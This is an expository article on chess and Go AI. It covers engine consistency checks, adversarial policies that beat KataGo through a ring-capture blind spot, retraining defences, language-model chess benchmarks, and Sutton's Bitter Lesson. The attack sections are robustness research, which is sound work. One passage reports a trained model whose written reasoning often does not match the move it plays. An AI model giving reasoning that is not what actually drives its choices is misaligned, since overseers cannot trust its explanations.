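Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in three tournaments against weakened engines. It played 100 games against each skill level from 0 to 4, on a scale that goes up to 20.

| Game | Opponents | Network's score | Place among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 | 61% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 | 36% | 5th |
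| Horde | Fairy-Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 | 15% | 6th |

The network's score against the same five opponents fell from 61 percent in standard chess to 36 percent in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position but keeps practically the same rules and goal. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the network's weaker play lasted beyond the opening. The scores measure the network's strength relative to its opponents, so Stockfish may have lost some strength in Chess960 too, but if so it lost less than the network did.

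On Lichess, the network's ratings were 1550 in very fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers concluded that it played the two almost equally well against Lichess opponents, and suggested that people also depend on memorised openings. The ratings are weak evidence that it played both equally well because they come from different pools. Its opponents were people in 14 percent of the standard games and 57 percent of the Chess960 games, and their average rating, including non-human opponents, was 1572 in standard games and 2041 in Chess960.

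In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king and wins by checkmating Black, while Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time and won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows 45, and 76 is the total for both colours. The network probably did better as Black because capturing pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess and is also Black's goal in Horde. Even so, the weakest setting of Fairy-Stockfish won 68 of its 100 games against the network.

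For this tournament, the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a separate program that supports chess variants, because ordinary Stockfish tries to checkmate the enemy king and White doesn't have one. Search works in new positions only if the rules and the goal match those in the program's code. When they change, a programmer has to rewrite the code, whereas a network needs new training data.

### Equivalent positions, different scores

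An engine can also contradict itself even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for positions that must have the same value but that Lc0 evaluated differently. For example, a position keeps its value if the two players' pieces and the side to move are swapped, or if the board is rotated when there are no pawns or castling rights. When a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after it must also have the same value.

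The researchers ran Lc0 with 400 simulations on 400,000 positions from a database of human games and on 200,000 random positions without pawns. The table shows how often two scores differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Check | Scores differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 0.6% |
| Playing the move Lc0 recommends | 0.2% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.05% |
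| Swapping the two sides | 0.01% |

Most failures occurred on boards without pawns, which are rare in real games. Part of the difference comes from the method, since the check on pawnless boards used the largest gap among several orientations of the board. But Lc0 also made mistakes in positions from real games. In one, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force mate.

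Searching with eight times as many simulations cut the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest contradictions and alters them to find worse ones. With 1,600 simulations, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of positions, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08 to 0.2 percent. Random tests therefore understate how many serious mistakes someone can find by looking for them. Stockfish also contradicted itself in every check. These searches were far smaller than those used in matches.

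Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tried a similar idea in Go and a related game, NoGo, but not in chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. The researchers added one or two stones that did not change who was winning, and looked for cases where the program then chose a losing move. They tested the Go program KataGo on positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They found such a case in each of the 19 games when KataGo used its network alone, and in 13 of them when it ran 50 simulations per move.

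An error like this matters in a game only if an opponent can bring about the position. Lan and colleagues added the extra stones directly to the board and had no method for leading KataGo into such positions through ordinary play.

### A blind spot in Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in the Go program KataGo. They trained an attacker, a neural network with its own tree search, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search predicted the reply by running KataGo's own network. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones with more search as it started to win.

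The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker found a much deeper weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points it touches. To exploit KataGo's cyclic-group weakness, the attacker builds a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one at a time. KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture,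 when it is too late.

The attacker is a poor Go player in general, and amateurs can beat it. With 600 simulations per move, it still beat a KataGo that searched far more:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are rough estimates because each comes from only 50 games. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already far stronger than any person, yet searching about 2,400 times as much reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion simulations.

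Search probably helps so little because KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring of stones throughout the search tree, so averaging the evaluations does not cancel the error. The search corrects the error only when it follows the attack almost to the capture, and the policy does little to steer it there. Fortresses cause the same problem in chess.

### Can people copy the attack?

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates his Go strength as roughly equivalent to that of an international master in chess,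 and explains the method in a few steps that other strong players can follow.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another Go program, which was running 100,000 search simulations per move. The attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's moves. These rates are low, but amateurs can beat the attacker, so it should never win against programs this strong.

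In a comment on the post, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the weakness comes from how the network counts a group's liberties. KataGo's network was convolutional, and could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to neighbouring stone. This works when the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a large ring, the totals can travel round it and count the same liberties repeatedly, so the ring looks safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games, so training provides little pressure to correct the count.

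Wu tested part of this by editing positions. Breaking the ring usually removed the mistake, even when the inner group was still surrounded. This shows that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties in the way he described. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in his general explanation, that the mistake came from a convolutional network combined with scarce data, but later work weakened the case for the convolutional network as a cause.

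### How far retraining helped

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5 percent when KataGo used 100,000.

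In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new attacker against each defended program to test whether stronger defences would last.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
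| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation that did the work. The researchers trained a different attacker for the later version, so the rise to 56 percent doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker.

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18 percent of its games, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each attacker it trained on. But the final attacker still won 42 percent of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations, after training with about a quarter as much computation as KataGo had used. Another attacker, from outside these rounds, trained with less than 5 percent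 of KataGo's computation and won 81 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations. It won only 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much less effective.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. One attacker instead induced the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper searches.

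The transformer result counts against Wu's idea that the convolutional design causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent who builds rings and so never learn how to respond to them. They did not test this explanation directly.

### Attacks on chess programs

There is much less evidence for chess. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained attackers in much the same way against their own AlphaZero-style chess and Go programs. In Go, the attacker learned to win by exploiting the scoring of unfinished positions, no matter how much the program searched. In chess, it beat a version of the program trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more.

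This failure does not show that strong chess engines are safe. The chess program was weak. With search, it beat Stockfish at skill level 5 of 20 but at no higher level. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The attack on KataGo avoided this problem by training first against weak versions of KataGo. The attacker also predicted details such as which player would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost. Nobody knows whether the same approach would work against a current Lc0 network.

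Chess may be harder to exploit than Go for several plausible reasons, though all are conjecture. A Go position typically has about 150 legal moves, five times as many as a chess position, so an attacker in chess has fewer ways to create unfamiliar positions. A blunder in chess often loses a piece or allows mate within a few plies, which even a short search can find, whereas capturing a large ring of stones in Go takes many moves. Draws also protect a chess engine, since misjudging a fortress usually turns a win into a draw, while a Go program that loses a large group usually loses the game. Stockfish also benefits from a very deep search.

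Another possibility is that few people have looked as hard for such weaknesses in chess. KataGo had been public for about three years, and professionals were using it for analysis, before anyone trained an attacker that exposed the ring weakness. Wang and colleagues recommended trying their method on strong programs for other games. In chess, the natural first target would be an Lc0 network playing from its policy alone. The attacker would start against early versions of the network and face more search as the attacker improved.

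## How do language models play chess?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict what comes next in a text. Its training text usually includes many chess games, because players write them down as lists of moves. After "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", the usual continuations are Bb5 and Bc4, both bishop moves. A program can play a whole game this way by adding the opponent's move to the record, having the model continue the text, and playing the move it produces. The model then does much the same job as a policy network, but it may receive only the moves that led to the current position, whereas a policy network receives the board itself.

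A model trained on game records imitates the players, but it can play better than they do. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that always plays the most probable move avoids many of them. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2024, according to Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*.

The best-known example of this kind of play is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose model for continuing text that OpenAI released in September 2023. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, it solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles and earned a rating of about 1755, close to AlphaZero's policy network. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite another estimate of about 1700 and note that the model writes only its move, without any reasoning.

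### Keeping track of the board

A game record lists moves, not where the pieces are. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, but it omits the square the knight came from. The record also never lists the pieces still on the board. A model could get through the opening by memorising common sequences, but after that it needs some way to work out the position.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model trained only to predict the next character of chess game records represents the board internally. Linear probes could recover the position from the model's activations. Karvonen then used the probes' results to edit the activations, which changed the board the model was working from. This is stronger evidence that the model uses an internal board than the probes alone.

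The model had also learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps to predict their next move. When Karvonen adjusted its activations to represent higher skill, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times. A text predictor's moves therefore depend partly on how strong the players seem, and a game record full of blunders may lead it to make more.

This small model has about 51 million parameters. Badanin tested it over 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, and measured its rating as 1873 on Stockfish's scale.

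### Why later chat models played worse

Most of the chat models that followed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct were far weaker at chess. In a public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, models play calibrated engines and one another. A program that plays random legal moves has a fixed rating of 400. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is rated 1643 after 118 games, GPT-4 is rated 6, GPT-4o is rated −53, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model of the same family, is rated −500.

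Language models that do worse than a player making random moves probably do so because they forfeit games by playing illegal moves. In these games, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more chance, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. GPT-4o's first attempt was legal only 83.5 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo's only 47.8 percent. GPT-4o also had no draws in 211 games, which points to forfeits as well.

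Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, found the same problem in an easier test. They had 44 models each play 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or used up ten exchanges without moving.

| Models | Won | Drew | Lost through invalid actions or running out of exchanges | Lost by checkmate |
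|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% | 2.8% |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models that don't do this almost never won, even though their opponent had no skill. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Max, could follow the instructions but could not force checkmate, and it drew 29 of its 30 games, which lasted an average of 197 plies, close to the 200-ply limit.

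One explanation for the weakness of chat models is their training data. Dionisopoulos and colleagues point out that chess games are abundant but developers rarely emphasise them in training. A company that happened to include more games, or better ones, would get a stronger player. This explanation is hard to check because companies seldom publish their training data.

Another possible explanation is that a conversation looks nothing like a game record, so a model may have learned to continue games but still play badly when a user asks it for a move. The 2,143-point gap between the two GPT-3.5 models fits this idea. So does a leaderboard summarised by Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, which ranked models separately for "continuation" and "reasoning". Gemini 3 Pro, a recent chat model from Google, led the continuation list with 1810, only 59 points below the leader of the reasoning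 list. If the continuation list tests what its name suggests, chat training does not always destroy the ability to continue a game.

The way the board is presented can also affect a language model's score within a single benchmark, though it would not affect a chess engine's. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 73 percent against the random player when Kolasani and colleagues drew the board with chess symbols, and 95 percent when they used FEN, the compact notation that chess programs use for positions. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with both. Each setting had only 30 games, so differences of ten points or so may be luck.

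### Written reasoning as a search

Dionisopoulos and colleagues describe a language model's reasoning as a search that the model guides itself. In chess it typically goes like this:

1. The model names a candidate move.
2. It writes the opponent's likely reply, then its own next move, and so on for a few plies.
3. It judges the position at the end of the line, usually in words ("Black's king is exposed").
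4. It repeats this for other candidates and plays the one that came out best.

This resembles the selective search that Shannon proposed and that human masters use. But an engine applies the rules exactly, whereas a language model has to produce each new position from what it has learned, usually without drawing the board again. If it leaves a moved pawn on its old square, every later step in that line may be wrong, and nothing in the procedure detects the mistake.

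Small error rates add up when a language model calculates. Suppose a model examines three candidate moves, each six plies deep, for a total of 18 moves. If it tracks the board correctly on 98 percent of moves, it gets all 18 right about 70 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent, it does so 91 percent of the time. An engine searches hundreds of millions of positions a second without such errors, while a model writes out a few dozen moves in a minute or so.

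Writing out a search makes a language model much stronger at chess. Google's Gemini 3 Flash lets users choose how much it reasons, so *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists separate results for it at four settings.

| Reasoning setting | Rating | Games | Legal on first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 328 | 20 | 92.4% | $0.02 |
| Low | 649 | 36 | 94.6% | $0.13 |
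| Medium | 1866 | 27 | 97.9% | $1.27 |
| High | 1755 | 18 | 98.3% | $2.46 |

Gemini's medium setting is about 1,500 points stronger than its minimal one and costs about 80 times as much. A search of 400 simulations added 440 to 480 points to the networks of Lc0 and AlphaZero, which already played well without search and had no problem with illegal moves. Part of Gemini's gain comes from forfeiting fewer games, so the rating difference overstates how much better it calculates.

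Reasoning also improves the quality of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues had Stockfish grade every move, counting it as a blunder if it cut the expected chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason, blundered on 31.3 percent of its moves, compared with 11.2 percent for o4-mini on its low reasoning setting and 4.2 percent on medium. The share of o4-mini's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8 percent on low to 19.5 percent on medium.

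More reasoning does not help indefinitely. Gemini 3 Flash rated no better at its high setting than at medium. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 1225, 1507, 1587 and 1495 at its four settings from lowest to highest, though the last three ratings are too close to rank with about 20 games per setting. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini suggest moves in parallel and another copy choose among them. This helped little, and five copies did slightly worse than three. Copies of one model probably tend to misjudge the same positions, much as the evaluations in an Lc0 tree tend to share errors.

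### Reasoning that does not choose the move

The text a model writes before its move is not always the reason for the move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to play chess using different sets of examples. Examples in one set gave a position and its best move, while those in another gave the best line for the next four to six plies and how much the engine's score changed along it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons in writing and receives a reward for a good answer.

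Both versions became about equally strong. In the version that had learned single moves, though, the final move often had no connection with the reasoning before it. The model still kept improving, so its moves probably came from something like an internal policy network rather than from the written reasoning. The version trained on whole lines mostly played the move that its reasoning supported. Another language model judged the consistency, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast between the two versions was clear.

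The team also tried to teach search directly. They wrote a program that explored lines with Stockfish and described the search in ordinary language, including bad moves and why they were abandoned. The text contained no errors, yet training on it produced a worse model than other data did. The program reused the same phrases, so most of the words taught the model phrasing and little about chess. A small test model soon predicted 71 percent of the text almost with certainty, compared with 24 percent for the best lines.

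Reinforcement learning cut the number of false statements in the reasoning, even though the reward depended only on the answers. The final model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tasks, but it played badly in full games against o3. The researchers suspected they had trained it on too few opening positions.

These results are a reason to be cautious about a claim in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which treats Gemini 3's written thoughts as evidence that it reasons strategically about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The thoughts may well guide the moves, since the same family of models plays much worse when it reasons less. But a model can also write sensible remarks about pawn structure and choose its move some other way.

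### Ratings in late 2026

Google and the data-science site Kaggle started Game Arena in August 2025 to compare language models through games. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess event, an exhibition knockout among eight models. According to Chessdom, the event used text input, with no tools and no checking of moves. Because a knockout depends on a few games, the organisers based the main ranking on a larger all-play-all event. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches for each pair of models, and Chessdom later reported more than 40. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking.

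o3, the winner of that exhibition, was still a weak player by human standards. Kolasani and colleagues measured it, on its low setting, at 758 on a scale based on the site chess.com, slightly above the site's average player. Saplin reports in *Can LLMs Play Chess* that in September 2025, GPT-5 could also beat an average chess.com player.

Models released since then are much stronger. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes several from autumn 2026. Each model receives the position in FEN and as a diagram, the moves so far, and its own earlier reasoning.

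| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
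| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top five is uncertain. The site estimates that 2243 corresponds to a FIDE rating of about 2130, the level of a strong club player and some way below a master.

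No later model on this list rated above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct until Gemini 3 Pro, released about two years after it in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro passed it by reasoning, and rates 1963 on its high setting but only 623 on medium. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the strongest model on the list that does not reason. Progress in general ability has not carried over evenly to chess. For example, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, rates only about 500 even on its highest setting.

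Language models still make illegal moves, though now rarely. Claude Fable 5.2 makes a legal first attempt on 98.2 percent of moves, so it would get through a 40-move game without an illegal first attempt about half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.8 percent, would do so more than nine times in ten. A human player of the same strength would almost never make an illegal move.

A language model's rating can vary widely between tests. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale also tied to Lichess, 484 points above its rating in the table. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, almost the same as in the table, so a constant difference between the scales cannot explain Sol's gap. The two tests used different opponents and starting positions, and each had Sol play at most 32 games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that only 5 of 13 papers on chess language models estimated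 a rating, and that those ratings could not fairly be compared.

### Giving a language model a search

A program can also take over the part of the search that language models do badly. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on several board games and tested two ways of searching with it. In the external version, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and stores the tree, while the network supplies the moves, new positions and evaluations. In the internal version, the network writes the search tree as text and then picks a move. According to Badanin, both versions reached grandmaster level in chess without a chess engine.

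In both versions the network has to apply the rules itself, so an illegal move or a misplaced piece could enter the tree, though training made such mistakes rare. The internal version succeeded, unlike the written-out search that harmed a 7-billion-parameter model, most likely because the network of Schultz and colleagues could already evaluate positions well.

ChessLFM, a small general language model trained on Stockfish's choices, plays better with a conventional search. Badanin rated it 1687 when it played its first choice and 2001 when it searched three plies deep, which took about 30 times as long per move.

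### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents Queen, which joins SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, to an Lc0 chess network with 240 million. The Lc0 network reads the board, and new connecting layers let the language model draw on that network's activations at every step of writing. Queen writes an explanation, a best move and an expected line of play.

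The researchers first trained only the connecting layers and new symbols for the squares and pieces. They used questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces attack d5, either now or after a given sequence of up to eight moves. Queen learned to locate the pieces after such a sequence with 99.97 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 96 percent on questions about legal moves, captures and attacks in the future position. A language model can therefore track a board several plies ahead very well, at least when it starts from a good reading of the position, but it makes more mistakes about what the pieces can do there.

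They then had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions and trained Queen on the 8,602 that recommended reasonable moves. This version rated 1782. After that, they improved it in seven rounds of a method modelled on AlphaZero's:

1. Queen explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are bad, Stockfish supplies a better one.
2. Queen explains each of the three resulting positions.
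3. Another language model combines these explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. If the new line is better than Queen's original one, according to Stockfish, it becomes a training example.

Queen learns to write in one pass what it previously found only after three more analyses. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with a median of 2730 for grandmasters in Lichess blitz.

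The final figure comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines, and its margin of error is up to about 160 points either way by Kolasani and colleagues' formula. Badanin measured Queen at 2354 on the Stockfish scale over 200 games. Even the smallest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, rated higher on that scale, at 2403. Queen took 35 seconds per move, while the small transformer took 8 milliseconds. Between 6 and 11 percent of Queen's answers were missing or illegal, and in those cases Badanin had the model choose again from the legal moves. Even at 6 percent, Queen would finish a 40-move game without such a failure only about one time in twelve.

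### How much of Queen's strength comes from Lc0?

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reported that Queen's rating falls from 2697 to 514 without the Lc0 network, but those two ratings come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network only from the first version, so the fair comparison is between that version's ratings with and without the network, 1782 and 514. The 514 is a floor, which they assigned because the model lost all 32 games.

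The experiment still shows that Queen depends on the Lc0 network. A version without the network received the position as a written list of pieces and was trained on the same questions. It found an acceptable first move in 9.7 percent of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9 percent for the version with the network. A version that kept the network but was not trained on the questions scored 1.3 percent and also lost every game, so the language model has to learn how to use the network's activations. Even with all its training, Queen is weaker than the network inside it, for which Novaknown gives a rating of 2987. The network's 290-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 84 percent against Queen.

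The researchers tested whether Queen simply copies Lc0's choice and adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose Lc0's move in 46 percent and another of Lc0's top five in 39 percent. That rules out exact copying. But Queen could choose a different move in these positions without playing much worse, so the test gives little evidence about whether it copies Lc0 when one move is clearly best.

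The puzzle results suggest a division of labour. The researchers tested whether a model's first move was sound and whether its whole expected line was free of mistakes. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Whole line sound, if the first move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
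| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

Queen finds more good first moves, but when the general models find one, they more often calculate the rest of the solution correctly. This would be expected if Queen's first moves come mainly from Lc0's recognition and the other models have to work theirs out. The figures are only suggestive, because Queen's extra successes may be in harder puzzles with longer lines.

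Queen's explanations are also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol judged how accurately they described ideas such as forks and pins, and gave them 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's explanations and 3.61 for its own. The judge may favour its own writing, but the researchers acknowledge that Queen describes motifs that are not on the board, and that their training method can carry these errors from one training round to the next.

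### Writing or calling an engine

A language model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and report its move. Its games would then show Stockfish's strength, and the model would contribute only the knowledge to use Stockfish. Many tests fall between this extreme and unaided play, so a rating means little unless we know which parts of the work the model did.

| Set-up | Who applies the rules? | Who judges positions? | Who calculates? |
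|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena's first chess event | The language model | The language model | The language model, in writing |
| LLM Chess | A program, which lists legal moves on request | The language model | The language model, in writing |
| External search of Schultz and colleagues | The language model | The language model | A tree-search program |
| Queen | The language model, using Lc0's reading of the board | Mostly the Lc0 network | The language model, in writing |
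| A model that calls Stockfish | Stockfish | Stockfish | Stockfish |

Giving a language model a list of the legal moves does not always help it. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list, Grok 3 Mini's score against the random player fell from 62 to 37 percent, but o4-mini's rose from 73 to 87 percent, a rise that could be due to chance.

Language models can also write chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) tested engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. Their ratings ranged from a few hundred to about 2096, which is close to the best that language models achieve when they choose the moves themselves. Some engines in unusual languages played only legal moves but searched too slowly to win. The top engine was written in Java, but another session in Java produced one rated 1509. The study attributes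 such differences mainly to the features each engine had and how rigorously the agent tested it. These ratings reflect the agent's programming skill and the speed of the language and computer, so an agent could write a strong engine and still be unable to choose a good move itself.

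## What does chess show about search and learning in other AI systems?

Chess programs became stronger by using more computation, both to search more positions and to learn from more of them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI as a whole has progressed in the same way. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

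Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human knowledge. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep gaining from more computation without limit. Besides chess and Go, he cited computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods a program needs to make discoveries itself.

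### How well chess fits

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, whose deep search dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. The example is less clear-cut than he made it, because Deep Blue also relied on a large evaluation function that its team had mostly tuned by hand. But his argument implies that learning would eventually replace such hand-written knowledge, and it did. Stockfish's developers removed their last hand-written evaluation rules in 2024, in a release they reported to be up to 27 Elo points stronger than the previous one. That release also had a better neural network, so removing the rules may have added little strength, but the engine clearly no longer needed them.

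Chess also gives a reason to doubt Sutton's view, because human design still helps. Monroe and colleagues found that, with their adaptable connections between squares, a network needed only about 60 percent of the parameters and computation to match one with a simple fixed encoding. That saving is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much computation, or roughly a year and a half of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years. On Sutton's view, larger general networks should make up the difference. The test used networks of 2.5 and 4 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether the advantage shrinks in a network as large as Leela-CF, which has 191 million.

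Stockfish's developers still choose what their network receives as input. They added threats in version 18, which gained up to 46 Elo points, and pairs of pawns in version 19, which gained up to 44, although both releases contained many other changes.

These designs contain a different kind of knowledge from Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's team decided how much a well-placed rook was worth, whereas Monroe and colleagues decided only to treat squares as the basic units and left training to determine how they relate. Sutton accepted some structure of this kind, citing with approval vision networks that keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions. Even convolution can become a limitation, since Lc0 gained more than 100 points by replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. In chess, learned judgement has replaced hand-written judgement, but designs that make learning more efficient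 remain valuable at the network sizes people have tested.

### A modern engine on a 1996 computer

Carlini tested whether a modern chess engine on an old computer would play like an old engine, as it would if only computation mattered. The test was on a desktop computer from the time of Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 64 megabytes of memory. He used Stockfish and Crafty, an engine from 1996, and had language models write the code that adapted them.

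| Engine on the Pentium Pro | Rating at 1 second per move | Rating at 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | 1999 | 2383 |
| Crafty with modern methods | 2718 | 2974 |
| Stockfish, direct port | 2496 | 2940 |
| Stockfish, tuned for the Pentium | 2846 | 3109 |

The margins of error run from 34 to 90 points. Carlini separated the effects of hardware and software by changing one at a time. Moving the 1996 Crafty to a modern processor, at one second per move, raised its rating from 1999 to 2614, a gain of 615 points. Keeping it on the Pentium and adding modern methods raised it to 2718, a gain of about 720 points. The two gains add up to the 1,335 points he reports in all, so software accounts for 54 percent of the total.

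That calculation treats the two gains as independent, but they may not be. In the table, ten times as long per move added 384 points to the old Crafty but only 256 to the modernised one. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the difference, but if faster hardware also helps the modern program less, the true total is below 1,335 and the share credited to each change depends on which is made first. A program's strength also depends on how well its code suits the processor. Stockfish gained 350 points at one second per move when Carlini adapted it to the Pentium, because its developers had designed it for modern processors.

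In a 100-game match, a modern engine running on the Pentium beat the 1996 Crafty running on modern hardware, with 78 wins, 17 draws and 5 losses. Its score of 86.5 percent is equivalent to a lead of about 320 Elo points.

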